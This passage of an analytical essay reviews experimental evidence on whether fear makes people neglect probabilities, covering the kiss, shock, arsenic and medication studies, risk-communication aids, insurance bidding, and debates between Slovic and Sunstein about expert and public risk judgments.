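The reversal has not held up. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an atlas of replication attempts, lists one attempt to repeat the 2001 research and marks it as failed. The attempt was part of Many Labs 2 (2018), which repeated 28 psychological findings in many countries. Among 7,218 people, 47% chose the kiss when it was unlikely and 51% when it was certain. The standardized effect size (*d*) was −0.08, which is tiny and in the opposite direction to the prediction, compared with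 0.74 in the original experiment.

Many Labs 2 repeated the kiss experiment but not the shock experiment. Its result is strong evidence against the general theory that any emotional outcome strongly influences choices even when it is unlikely. It is weaker evidence about fear, since a person can be calm about an imaginary kiss and still dread pain. But the shock result came from the same research program and needs its own large replication.

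In 2008, Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked Harvard law students how much money they would demand to accept a chance of a shock, either right after class or a year later. If a student's price was below the amount the experimenters would pay, the deal would go ahead at the experimenters' price, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. For a shock after class, the median demand was $50 whether the chance was 1% or 100%. For a shock a year later, it was $50 at 1% and $100 at 100%.

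Zeckhauser and Sunstein found no significant difference in price between the probabilities, and they wrote in the abstract of their published paper that the price "did not vary". The experiment was too small to support such a firm statement. Only 70 students took part, with as few as 12 in a group, and a few enormous demands made the averages erratic. The mean demand for a guaranteed shock was $1,283 after class and $1,966 a year later, compared with $661 and $824 for a 1% chance. These differences are large and in the direction standard theory predicts, though chance could have produced them. Some students may also have wanted a minimum fee for taking part, which would not depend on the probability.

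### Arsenic in drinking water

In his own experiment, Sunstein asked 83 University of Chicago law students for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, a risk that American regulators were then debating. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000. Half the groups read only that it was a risk of cancer. The others also read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. Students chose one of seven amounts, from $0 to "$800 or more".

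Sunstein expected the tenfold difference in risk to affect payments when the description was plain, but to have little or no effect when it was vivid. The table gives mean payments, with medians in parentheses.

| Description of the cancer | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Both risks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $71.25 ($25) | $194.44 ($100) | $129.61 ($50) |
| Vivid | $132.95 ($100) | $241.30 ($100) | $188.33 ($100) |
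| Both descriptions combined | $103.57 ($50) | $220.73 ($100) | $161.45 ($100) |

The tenfold increase in risk raised the mean payment by 173% when the description was plain and by 81% when it was vivid. The difference between these increases is the key result because it measures whether feeling reduced people's sensitivity to probability, but it was not statistically significant. Sunstein acknowledges this, but calls the result "highly suggestive" and consistent with other findings. The vivid description did not significantly affect payments overall either. Only probability had a clear effect, with the higher risk slightly more than doubling the mean payment across both descriptions.

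In dollars, though, the higher risk raised the mean payment by almost as much for the vivid description ($108) as for the plain one ($123). The vivid wording seems to have added roughly $50 at either level of risk, and the percentage increase for the vivid description was smaller mainly because it started from a higher base. If the students had simply judged the gruesome cancer to be a worse death, the vivid wording should have raised both payments by the same proportion, not the same amount. One would expect a fixed addition if people were paying partly to get rid of an unpleasant thought.

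Zeckhauser and Sunstein later described a second run of the experiment, with 67 Harvard law students, and its results were much more favorable to the thesis:

| Description of the cancer | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $59.21 ($25) | $241.25 ($100) |
| Vivid | $211.67 ($200) | $250.00 ($100) |

The tenfold increase in risk multiplied the mean payment by about four for the plain description and by only 1.2 for the vivid one. The median payment for the vivid description was higher at the lower risk. This time the difference between the two descriptions was statistically significant.

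The abstract of Zeckhauser and Sunstein's published paper reports that payments to eliminate the vividly described risk "did not vary despite a 10-fold variation in risk". That is much stronger than the Chicago results support, since payments for the vividly described risk rose by 81% there. It is a fair summary of the Harvard results, but only 28 students there read the vivid description, so the true increase could have been considerable without being statistically significant.

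The response options may also have hidden some of the students' sensitivity to probability. A student who would pay $200 to eliminate the smaller risk would have to pay $2,000 to respond in proportion to the larger one, but the highest option was "$800 or more". The students who read the vivid description offered more to begin with, so their answers had less room to rise with the probability. An experiment that let people write in any amount would avoid this problem.

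The two experiments are modest evidence for the weak form of Sunstein's thesis. Their results were in the same direction, but they involved 150 law students, hypothetical payments and a scale that favored the hypothesis.

### Outrage and worry

Outrage, like fear, might lead people to give less weight to probability. Peter Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, and his colleagues compared radiation from nuclear waste with radiation from radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. They expected people to be outraged by nuclear waste, because someone is to blame for it, but not by radon.

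Sunstein reports that people responded to nuclear waste in the same way whether the risk was one in 100,000 or one in a million. Zeckhauser and Sunstein report that the difference in risk did affect responses to radon. When the stated risks were identical, people saw nuclear waste as a much greater threat than radon and were much more inclined to act. Sandman's team calculated that outrage had almost as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Showing people how the risk compared with normal levels reduced the effect of outrage, but it was still nearly equal to that of a 2,000-fold difference.

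The 4,000-fold figure may mean that outrage has an enormous effect, or that even an enormous difference in risk has a small effect on how threatened people say they feel. Participants gave ratings and stated intentions, which have a limited range, and none of them had to pay for protection.

Outrage may also be a response to something other than the chance of harm. Zeckhauser and Sunstein acknowledge that people may want compensation for the outrage itself, whatever the odds. A homeowner who objects to a company's waste may be objecting to the company's conduct, which doesn't become ten times less offensive when the risk is ten times smaller. The experiments show that some reactions are insensitive to probability, but they can't establish that those reactions are mistakes.

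The clearest cases of complete insensitivity to probability are in feelings rather than decisions. In experiments where people waited for an electric shock, their bodily reaction increased with the strength of the shock but, according to Sunstein, not with its probability. In one such experiment, people's hearts responded no differently to a 50% chance of a shock than to a certain one. In another study he describes, people stated the most they would pay for risky investments. Their prices depended on the probabilities of gain and loss, but their reported worry hardly did.

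This separation matters for the traveler who refuses to fly. If she knows she will be terrified for the whole flight, whether the chance of a crash is one in a million or one in ten million, then refusing to fly to avoid that terror is not an error about probability. Sunstein notes that people may refuse to fly partly because they expect to be anxious. Anticipated anxiety could also explain some of the flat payments in the shock experiments, since a person facing a 1% chance of a shock still has to wait to find out whether it will come.

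The Harvard shock experiment is some evidence against the idea that anxious waiting accounts for the high prices. Zeckhauser and Sunstein expected students to demand more for a shock a year away, because they would have longer to dread it, but found no significant difference. However, the groups were small, and the students may not have foreseen how much they would worry.

### Two models of a frightened choice

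Researchers have turned the disagreement between weighting and neglect into two models that can be tested on the same choices. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, applied them to choices between medications. The weighting model is a version of prospect theory, in which a person replaces the probability *p* of an outcome with a decision weight:

w(*p*) = δ*p*^γ / (δ*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)

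γ controls how sensitive the weight is to probability. When γ and δ are both 1, the weight equals the probability. As γ falls, the curve becomes steeper near 0% and 100% and flatter in the middle. δ raises or lowers the whole curve, so a person with a high δ gives a possible loss a lot of weight at most probabilities. The model counts a loss of *x* francs as *x*^α, where α is at most 1, so people can respond less than proportionally to the size of a loss. In the model, a person multiplies the weight by the value of the loss and chooses the option with the smaller result.

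The other model is the minimax rule, under which a person ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Suppose two medications work equally well, but one has a 15% chance of causing fever and the other a 10% chance of causing insomnia. A patient would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid certain fever and 25 to avoid certain insomnia. The expected losses are:

Fever drug: 0.15 × 20 = 3.00 francs

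Insomnia drug: 0.10 × 25 = 2.50 francs

A patient who minimizes expected loss takes the insomnia drug, while one who follows minimax ignores the percentages, compares the losses of 20 and 25, and takes the fever drug.

The weighting model can lead to either choice. Suter and colleagues estimated its parameters for each participant, once for losses of money and once for side effects. For money, the averages were γ = 0.49, δ = 1.72 and α = 0.32. For side effects, they were γ = 0.34, δ = 5.58 and α = 0.49. With the side-effect values, the weight of a 15% chance is:

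w(0.15) = 5.58 × 0.15^0.34 / (5.58 × 0.15^0.34 + 0.85^0.34) ≈ 0.76

The weight of a 10% chance is 0.73, so a probability 1.5 times as large gets only 4% more weight. The table shows the resulting choices. Each row uses a different scale, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

| Rule | Fever drug | Insomnia drug | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 3.00 | 2.50 | Insomnia drug |
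| Weighting, values for money | 1.11 | 1.04 | Insomnia drug |
| Weighting, values for side effects | 3.28 | 3.51 | Fever drug |
| Minimax | 20 | 25 | Fever drug |

A patient who heavily distorts the probabilities makes the same choice as one who ignores them. To distinguish the two, a researcher would have to make fever more likely. With the side-effect values, the patient who distorts the probabilities switches to the insomnia drug once the chance of fever passes about 31%, while a minimax patient, who ignores them, still takes the fever drug when fever is 90% likely.

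Mathematically, neglect is the extreme case of probability weighting. As γ approaches zero, w(*p*) approaches the constant δ/(δ + 1) for every probability between 0% and 100%. A person who gives every probability the same weight can only compare the outcomes, as minimax does when each drug has a single side effect. The experiments therefore have to establish how close people come to this extreme.

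### The medication experiments

Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (2014), designed a test that makes its comparisons within each person. Participants first imagined an illness that two drugs treated equally well, but one drug always caused a particular side effect. For each of 12 side effects, from fatigue to memory loss, they stated how much extra they would pay for the drug without it.

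They then chose between pairs of drugs, each with some chance of one side effect. They also chose between pairs of monetary losses with the same probabilities, where each side effect was replaced by the person's own price for it. The patient above would choose once between fever and insomnia, and once between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25. If the prices are accurate and people decide the same way about money and illness, the two choices should match.

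In the first experiment by Pachur and colleagues, with 40 students in Basel, the average participant reversed 46% of their choices between the money and side-effect versions. In the third experiment, with 96 students, expected value best described 73% of participants when they chose between losses of money, while minimax best described 76% when the same people chose between side effects. The shift was smaller in the first experiment, where expected value best described 60% of participants for money and minimax best described 45% for side effects.

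The reversals were systematic. When a student switched and the two rules disagreed, the student followed expected value for money and minimax for side effects about 86% of the time. Random mistakes would have produced the opposite pattern about as often.

The third experiment also recorded which information the students looked at. Outcomes and probabilities were hidden behind boxes on a screen, and students clicked a box to see its contents. When choosing between losses of money, they opened outcome boxes and probability boxes equally often, about 5.5 times each per problem. When choosing between side effects, they opened outcome boxes 4.5 times and probability boxes 4.0 times.

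This is good evidence that people paid less attention to probability when the outcome was a side effect. It is also evidence against taking the 76% figure literally. A person following minimax would not need the probabilities, yet the students looked at them nearly as often as at the outcomes. Some may have looked at the probabilities and then disregarded them. Others probably gave them a little weight, but the only categories in the analysis were expected value, minimax and guessing.

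Suter and colleagues addressed this problem by testing minimax against the weighting model for each person. They gave 82 students 44 pairs of drugs and 44 matching pairs of monetary losses, with more very small and very large probabilities than before. The students chose the same option in 54.7% of the matched pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. However, the researchers had designed 40 of the 44 problems so that one drug had a milder but more likely side effect than the other, and the two kinds of decision would probably agree more often in everyday choices.

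The new comparison reduced the apparent extent of neglect. These are the results for the 42 students who saw the side effects without their prices:

| Best-fitting model | Losses of money | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Probability weighting | 95% | 29% |
| Minimax | 0% | 31% |
| Neither | 5% | 40% |

Minimax fitted hardly anyone when money was at stake and nearly a third of people when side effects were. But weighting fitted almost as many, and the largest group followed neither model. Suter and colleagues conclude that strong feeling leads some people, but not everybody, to use a simple rule that ignores probability, which is a much narrower claim than one would infer from the earlier figure of 76%.

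The large unclassified group raises a further doubt. The monetary amounts in these experiments are exact, but the price of a side effect is one person's guess at what a week of insomnia is worth. An error in the guess can easily make someone who weighs outcomes against probabilities appear not to, because that calculation depends on *how much* worse insomnia is than fever. Minimax depends only on which is worse, and people are more likely to get that right. Errors in the prices would therefore produce some of the shift toward minimax even if nobody changed how they decide. Pachur and colleagues reject this explanation because such errors should also have left more people unclassified, and in their experiments they did not. In the later experiment, however, the unclassified share rose from 5% to 40%.

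It is also unclear whether feeling causes the gap. Words such as "fever" not only arouse more emotion than sums of money but may also be harder to multiply by a percentage. Suter and colleagues tested this by showing the other 40 students each side effect beside the price they had put on it. The prices made no significant difference to the students' choices. This weakens the arithmetic explanation, though the students may have ignored the prices or no longer agreed with them.

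The difference in feeling was small for such a large difference in behavior. When students rated how upset they would be on a scale from 1 to 10, the side effects averaged 6.3 and the matching losses 5.7. Within each type, Suter and colleagues also found lower sensitivity to probability for the more upsetting outcomes (γ of 0.22 against 0.29 for side effects, and 0.23 against 0.42 for losses of money). This is the most direct evidence that feeling itself matters, but the more upsetting losses were also far larger, with a median of 200 francs against 15, so the effect may come from the size of the stakes.

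Another possible cause is that strong feeling uses up attention, leaving people with too little to weigh outcomes against probabilities. If so, hurrying them should widen the gap. Philips, Pachur and colleagues tested this in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?* with 153 psychology students in Belgium, telling about half of them to choose as fast as possible. The hurried students took a median of 3.0 seconds per choice, compared with 4.8 for the others.

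Philips and colleagues also found a gap between choices about side effects and choices about money, but time pressure did not widen it. A close relative of minimax, in which people choose the option whose worst outcome would upset them less, best described about 61% of students choosing between side effects, with or without time pressure. For money, more than 80% in both groups followed expected value. On two other measures the gap was slightly smaller under time pressure, although one of those differences disappeared after the researchers removed problems in which one option was better in every respect.

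This is evidence against the idea that frightened people cannot use probabilities. It is limited because the time pressure was mild, and the hurried students did not report feeling more stressed. Philips and colleagues speculate that people may instead want to avoid regret. A patient may expect to blame herself more for risking memory loss than for risking fever, however small the chance. If this is right, some of these people have looked at the odds and decided that avoiding regret matters more.

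### The missing small probabilities

The medication experiments provide little direct evidence about the risks that prompted Sunstein's essay. The lowest probability any of the three teams used was 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million, and Pachur and colleagues used none below 0.5%. The annual risk from a pollutant or a reactor may be thousands of times smaller.

The models can't establish how people weigh a one-in-a-million chance, because their predictions differ widely outside the range of the data. With the average values for side effects, the weight would be 0.048, which is 48,000 times the actual probability. The typical weighting curve in the earlier literature gives 0.002. For a person who follows minimax, a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as a certainty. People might instead treat such a small chance as zero, in which case a medication's worst side effect would stop mattering at probabilities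 where the models give it far more weight than its actual probability.

The arsenic and nuclear-waste experiments did use risks as small as one in a million, which makes them more relevant despite their weaker designs. In the arsenic experiments, even among students who read the plain description, mean payments rose only about 2.7-fold in Chicago and fourfold at Harvard when the risk rose tenfold. The word "cancer" may have frightened these students without any gruesome details, as Zeckhauser and Sunstein suggest, or they may have struggled with such small numbers whether or not they were afraid.

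## Can people tell one tiny probability from another?

If calm people also respond weakly to differences among tiny probabilities, dread isn't necessarily why people would pay about the same to avoid a dreaded hazard when its probability changes. Sunstein accepts that the response is weak whether or not emotions are involved. In one study he cites, people deciding whether to buy a product warranty did not mention the chance of a breakdown. In another, people making imaginary business decisions rarely asked for probabilities. The probability of harm also made little difference to what people would pay for safer oysters or for produce with less pesticide on it.

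In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) studied how people judge the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant. Sunstein reports that the average payment for insurance was the same whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. It was also about the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. In each set, the largest risk was about 100 times the smallest. Chemical accidents can frighten people, so these figures alone don't rule out fear as the reason. But each participant saw only one of the probabilities, so a simpler explanation may be that they had nothing to compare it with.

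### A number seen alone

A number is hard to judge with nothing to compare it to. The psychologist Christopher Hsee studied this problem, using the term "evaluability". In one of his studies, people priced second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Among people who saw only one dictionary, those shown the intact one offered more, because anyone can judge a torn cover but few know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. People who saw both offered more for the larger one.

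A one-in-a-million risk, like the number of entries in a dictionary, is hard to judge without a comparison. Sunstein points out that risks of 4 in 100,000 and 7 in 100,000 both seem small, so people who see either one by itself will probably pay about the same to remove it.

Kunreuther and colleagues told people about other risks for comparison, such as that of dying in a car accident, to see whether they could then tell a safer plant from a more dangerous one. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to do this, with detailed scenarios placed along a scale of probability.

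### Two risks, one person

In a British national survey that Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues published in 1985, people who considered two risks did not respond in proportion to the difference between them, which suggests that evaluability is not the whole problem. Sunstein reports that a large change in the probability made no difference to what over 40% of respondents would pay.

Some of these people had trouble with the numbers. The interviewers asked respondents to imagine facing two risks of death and to choose which one to reduce. They could cut one from 2 to 1 in 100,000, or the other from 20 to 15 in 100,000. The second option removes five times as much risk, but 47% chose the first. They may have chosen it because it halves the smaller risk, while the other option removes only a quarter of the larger one.

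In a later survey on non-fatal road injuries, published in 1995, Jones-Lee and colleagues asked 414 people how much they would pay for a car safety feature that reduced their own risk of a permanent disability, once by 4 in 100,000 and once by 12 in 100,000. Morrison (2000) reanalyzed their answers one by one in *Embedding and Substitution in Willingness to Pay*. On average, respondents offered £103 for the smaller reduction and £125 for the larger, or about 20% more for three times the protection.

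| Payment for the larger reduction | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| More than for the smaller one | 43.5% |
| The same amount, between £0 and the maximum | 33.8% |
| Less than for the smaller one | 10.4% |
| Nothing for either | 4.1% |
| The maximum, "more than £500", for both | 3.6% |
| Missing answers | 4.6% |

Morrison then removed everyone who had offered less for the larger reduction, or the same amount for both if that amount fell between the two limits. The rest still offered only 55% more for the larger reduction. Practice did not help much either. Of 48 people who answered the two questions again later, 28 offered more for the larger reduction, up from 25 the first time.

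Morrison suggests that each payment has two parts, a general amount for being safer on the road and a specific amount for the reduction offered. The median payments were £50 and £70. If, for example, the general amount was £35, people were paying £15 for the smaller reduction and £35 for the larger, a ratio of 2.3, much closer to three. If answers about an ordinary car part can contain a fixed sum, the fixed sum in the Chicago arsenic experiment is weaker evidence of fear.

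The problem matters to officials who use such surveys to set priorities. Morrison used the payments to score the disability on a scale from 0 (death) to 100 (normal health). The score was 42 when calculated from the smaller reduction and 73 from the larger, though the injury was the same.

Discussion does not seem to remove this insensitivity. It persisted when Beattie, Covey and colleagues, in *On the contingent valuation of safety and the safety of contingent valuation*, let people talk over the safety issues and revise their answers.

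### Dots and ladders

Pictures have worked better. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, asked Americans what they would pay for a side-impact air bag that would lower their annual risk of dying in a crash to 1.5 in 10,000. Each person was given only one figure for the current risk, either 2.0 or 2.5 in 10,000. The reduction from 2.5 was twice as large as the reduction from 2.0, so it should have been worth about twice as much to the people offered it.

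The researchers mailed most participants one of three visual aids before interviewing them by telephone. Two were ladders of risks. One was linear and the other was logarithmic, so equal distances on it stood for equal ratios between risks. Both ladders included familiar dangers, such as lightning and house fires, and compared probabilities to one death in a community, such as a small town for 1 in 10,000 or a city for 1 in a million. The third aid was a large sheet with 25,000 dots. A fourth group received no aid.

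Preliminary results from 1,104 interviews appear in EPA's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999), a volume of workshop papers:

| Visual aid | Payment for the larger reduction as a multiple of the smaller |
|---|---|
| 25,000 dots | 1.92 |
| Logarithmic ladder | 1.65 |
| Linear ladder | 1.37 |
| None | 1.10 |

In their final analysis, Corso and colleagues found that payments depended on the size of the risk reduction when people saw any of the three aids, but not when they saw none. Only the answers of people who saw the dots or the logarithmic ladder were consistent with payments strictly proportional to the reduction.

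This is the best evidence that much of the insensitivity comes from the numbers rather than from fear. A sheet of dots doesn't make death in a car crash less frightening, yet people who saw it responded almost in line with the standard theory. But the estimates are imprecise. The true multiple for the dots could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.9, and in the preliminary data the difference between the dots and no aid falls just short of statistical significance at the usual level. The risks were also about 100 times larger than one in a million, and showing a one-in-a-million risk as a single dot would have taken 40 sheets.

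Verbal comparisons have a weaker record. In an earlier survey, Hammitt and Graham translated probabilities into minutes in a year, so that 20 in 100,000 became 105 minutes. They found that this did not make payments more sensitive to the size of the risk. In one of their surveys, 32% of respondents did not know that 5 in 100,000 is smaller than 1 in 10,000. Other researchers in the EPA volume say this confusion largely disappears when all the risks have the same denominator.

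However, *The Willingness To Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions* (Alberini, Krupnick and colleagues, 2001) found that survey respondents in both Canada and the United States would pay more for larger reductions in risk. Markets may reflect differences in risk even better than surveys do. Sunstein notes that car prices reflect differences in the risk of serious accidents, and he suggests that a minority of attentive buyers may be enough to move prices even if everyone else ignores the figures.

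### Nothing or too much

Average payments can also hide two opposite reactions. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) ran experiments in which people could lose real money and bid for insurance against the loss. In the first, the loss was $4 and its probability ranged from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss at every probability except 1%. At 1%, where the expected loss was 4 cents, some people bid nothing and others bid far more.

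McClelland and colleagues then raised the loss to $40, kept the chance at 1%, and let people play 50 rounds. The split persisted. Few people can have dreaded losing $40 in a laboratory, and everyone knew the probability, so neither strong emotion nor a mistaken belief about the odds explains the high bids well.

If half the participants had bid nothing and the other half 80 cents, the average would have been 40 cents, exactly the expected loss, even though nobody bid that amount. The average of 87% that Mankaï and colleagues found when they pooled insurance studies could result from a similar split.

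Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues write in *High Stakes Decision Making* that the people who bid nothing seem to treat the probability as effectively zero. Sunstein describes a threshold below which people pay little or nothing and above which they pay much more than the expected loss. Slovic and colleagues had already proposed a threshold in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), after finding that people in the laboratory bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against rare large ones. Theil points out in *To Insure or not to Insure?* that later studies found a somewhat smaller effect.

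Ignoring risks below a threshold can be reasonable. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, argue that a person who maximizes expected utility may still skip insurance because finding out the true probability of a rare event takes time and effort. A 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $200,000 has an expected cost of $2, too little to justify an evening of research. This plausibly explains why some homeowners never look into flood cover, but it doesn't explain the zero bids in the laboratory, where researchers told people the probability.

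The stakes in those experiments were so small that some participants may not have bothered to think. Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, therefore used large sums and very small probabilities. Again, many people would pay nothing for protection and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers left the probability vague, fewer people refused to pay, and those who did pay offered more. Making that vague probability 1,000 times larger had almost no effect.

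Schade and colleagues also found that when the probability was vague, people's worry affected their payments much more than how likely they thought the loss was. So feeling does seem to affect who pays and how much. But that differs from the claim that feeling makes people insensitive to probability, since the people in this experiment who paid nothing were ignoring a small risk too.

### The last step to zero

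If people sort risks into "safe" and "unsafe", they should care most about changes that move a risk from one category to the other. Consistent with this, Sunstein reports that people are much less enthusiastic about reducing a risk from 4% to 3% than from 1% to zero, a pattern known as the certainty effect.

Probability weighting predicts the same thing. On the typical weighting curve, doubling a tiny probability multiplies its weight by only about 1.36, so if a one-in-a-million risk has a weight of 1, a two-in-a-million risk has a weight of about 1.36. Cutting the risk from two in a million to one in a million then reduces the weight by about 0.36. Cutting it from one in a million to zero reduces the weight by 1, nearly three times as much, even though both cuts prevent the same number of deaths.

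Some of the extra payment may be reasonable, because a family whose water contains no arsenic can stop testing it and thinking about it, while a family with a slightly reduced risk cannot. The certainty effect also complicates the arsenic experiments, in which students paid to *eliminate* the risk at both levels. If part of each payment was for reaching zero, the payments would have risen less than tenfold regardless of how the students felt about cancer. The air-bag survey avoided this problem because the risk never fell below 1.5 in 10,000.

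### Reading about a risk and living with it

In nearly all of these studies, people learned the probability from a description. Outside the laboratory, they mostly learn about risks from what happens to them, and this can lead them to give small probabilities too little weight instead of too much, as they usually do.

Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev demonstrated the reversal in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). One of their problems was a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32, an expected loss of 3.2. One group read these figures. The other group saw two unlabeled buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to see what it produced before making one choice that counted. Of those who read the figures, 64% took the certain loss, as if they gave the rare loss a lot of weight,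 compared with only 28% of those who learned by pressing the buttons.

Part of the reason is that people stop sampling early. The typical participant pressed the buttons about 15 times in all, or seven or eight times each. The chance of never seeing a 10% event in seven tries is:

0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

Nearly half of the people who tried the risky button seven times would therefore never have seen it produce a loss. A description, by contrast, states the rare loss alongside the certain one. Only about 25 people in each group faced this problem, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the reversal also appeared in other problems with rare outcomes.

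Hertwig and colleagues found that people mostly avoided a rare loss when they read about it and mostly risked it when they had learned about it from their own experience. People were assigned to the two groups at random, so a difference in temperament is unlikely to explain this result. The split in the insurance experiments, however, could have arisen because some people were more worried than others.

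Driving shows how experience can mislead. In a study that Sunstein cites, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt when told that the chance of being killed was 0.00000025 per trip, or one in 4 million. Over 50 years of three trips a day, or about 55,000 trips, that risk adds up to about 1.4%. Nearly 99 out of 100 drivers who travel this much will never have a fatal crash, and each safe journey will seem to confirm that the belt is unnecessary. The same drivers hear about plane crashes from the news, which doesn't report the flights that land safely. A person of ordinary caution can therefore ignore one small risk every morning and refuse to take another that is no larger.

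## Do experts and the public disagree about facts, values or culture?

In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared how the public and its own experts ranked environmental problems, a comparison that opens Sunstein's *The Laws of Fear*. The public's five greatest health worries included nuclear waste, radiation from reactor accidents, factory pollution of rivers and lakes, and hazardous waste dumps. The experts rated none of these "high" and did not rank the two nuclear risks. The public put indoor air pollution and indoor radon at the bottom of its list, but the experts rated both "high". The EPA noted with some concern that its policies and budget seemed to follow the public's list.

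Difficulty with tiny probabilities would make the public's ranking of risks less precise, but it would not reverse it. Slovic thinks the public considers things that experts leave out. Sunstein thinks the public is mostly mistaken about the facts. The legal scholar Dan Kahan thinks people tend to hold whatever beliefs about risk fit the values of their social group. The camps overlap, since Slovic co-wrote much of Kahan's work.

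### A broader idea of risk

Suppose two hazards each kill 50 people a year. One kills skiers, and the other kills residents of a poor district downwind of a smelter whose owners and customers live elsewhere. Someone who measures risk in deaths will call the two equal, but most people will not. Slovic concluded from the rating maps that people who see a difference are not confused. In a passage Sunstein quotes, Slovic calls the public's idea of risk "much richer than that of experts" and says that it reflects legitimate concerns. On this "rival rationality" view, experts and the public should respect each other's insights.

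Slovic argues that when people's judgment of a risk differs from its death count, they may be judging something other than deaths, rather than estimating deaths wrongly. He does not claim that the public is right about everything, and he documented many of its mistakes himself.

The idea has had some influence on policy. When the EPA valued the benefits of removing arsenic from drinking water, it raised the monetary value of the risk by 7% in one version of the calculation because people had not chosen the exposure and could not control it. This adjustment is very small compared with the factor of 1,000 that Starr thought he had found between voluntary and involuntary risks.

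The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette attacked the expert side of the comparison in *Risk and Rationality* (1991). She argued that expert assessments also contain value judgments, so it is wrong to contrast the experts' "actual" risk with the public's merely "perceived" risk. A simple case shows how a value judgment can get into a number. Suppose a chemical gives tumors to 10% of mice at 10,000 times the dose that people get from their water. If mice and people are equally sensitive and the risk falls in step with the dose, the human risk is:

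0.10 × 1/10,000 = 10 in a million

An analyst who assumes that small doses do no harm will estimate their risk as zero. When the data can't show whether small doses are harmful, the analyst's choice of assumption depends partly on whether they think it is worse to alarm people needlessly or to leave them exposed. Shrader-Frechette thought that analysts should lean toward protecting the public in such cases.

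Her argument is strong for suspected carcinogens and weak for car crashes, where the experts mostly count deaths. It also supports the public's ranking less than it first seems to. Radon and nuclear waste both harm people through radiation, so a more cautious assumption about low doses would raise the estimates for both, but would give no reason to put one at the top of the list and the other at the bottom.

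### Missing facts and hidden costs

Sunstein's reply to Slovic relies heavily on Slovic's own data. Slovic and his colleagues asked toxicologists and laypeople whether they agreed with statements such as "If you are exposed to a carcinogen, then you are likely to get cancer." Pluralities or majorities of laypeople tended to agree, while toxicologists usually disagreed overwhelmingly. Sunstein finds three beliefs behind the lay answers: that things are either safe or dangerous, that natural substances are safer than manufactured ones, and that risk can be eliminated entirely. It is hard to describe any of these beliefs as a richer set of values. The statement about carcinogens leaves out the dose, so someone who believes it will overestimate the danger of a trace of pesticide.

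Sunstein also doubts that the features on the rating scales cause people's fears. Researchers supplied scales for features such as catastrophic potential and fairness, which participants had not brought up themselves, and a person who believes that a hazard kills many people may simply rate it worse on all of them. He points out that in the list of 90 hazards, people ranked smoking ninth for risk and marijuana 85th, though smoking is no less voluntary. They ranked pesticides and herbicides seventh and eighth, but food preservatives 35th and food irradiation 39th. Differences in choice or fairness don't plausibly explain these gaps, and Sunstein suggests that people just think smoking and pesticides kill more people.

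As a test, he proposes asking people how many deaths each hazard causes and checking whether their errors match their disagreements with experts. He believes Slovic's findings on causes of death already suggest that they do. But Slovic's 1979 comparison of laypeople and experts, which came close to running this test, had mixed results. Mistakes about deaths in an ordinary year did not fully explain laypeople's ratings, but their fear of nuclear power was accompanied by a factual belief that a reactor disaster could be enormously deadly.

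Sunstein also attributes error to people noticing only the dangers or only the benefits of a choice. He takes this from the social scientist Howard Margolis, who argued that people react to whatever is "on screen". If they notice only the danger, they think "better safe than sorry" and demand regulation. If they notice only the benefits, they think "nothing ventured, nothing gained" and regard regulators as fanatics. They compare the two only when they notice both. Experts usually do, which may be why they worry about pesticides less than the public does. Laypeople are calmer about X-rays, whose benefits everyone can see.

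Margolis's best example is the removal of asbestos from New York's schools. Parents demanded it, although experts thought the risk was small, but turned against it when they learned that the work would close schools for weeks. Sunstein concludes that once the parents saw the drawbacks of removal, they thought much more like experts. But they may have thought asbestos just as dangerous as before and decided that several weeks without school was worse. Their reversal is therefore poor evidence that they had been wrong about the risk, though it is good evidence that they had overlooked a drawback of removal.

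Better evidence comes from an experiment by Slovic and his colleagues, who gave people new information about either the risks or the benefits of a technology. People who learned that its benefits were high lowered their estimate of its risks, and people who learned that its risks were low raised their estimate of its benefits. This looks like a mistake, because a food preservative doesn't become less toxic by being more useful. Slovic explains it by the affect heuristic, in which good news makes people like the preservative more, and they then judge everything about it more favorably. This fits the results better than the mistake Margolis described, which was overlooking the benefits. Someone who had only overlooked the benefits would think better of the preservative overall after learning of them, but wouldn't change their estimate of its toxicity.

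In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein adds that experts who count expected deaths must take probability into account, whereas frightened people may ignore it. He argues that people who treat a 1% chance of harm as nearly equivalent to a 99% chance are thinking less clearly than experts, rather than just differently. The experiments on shocks, arsenic and medications support the weak form of neglect better than the strong form, but even the weak form would push the public's priorities away from the experts'.

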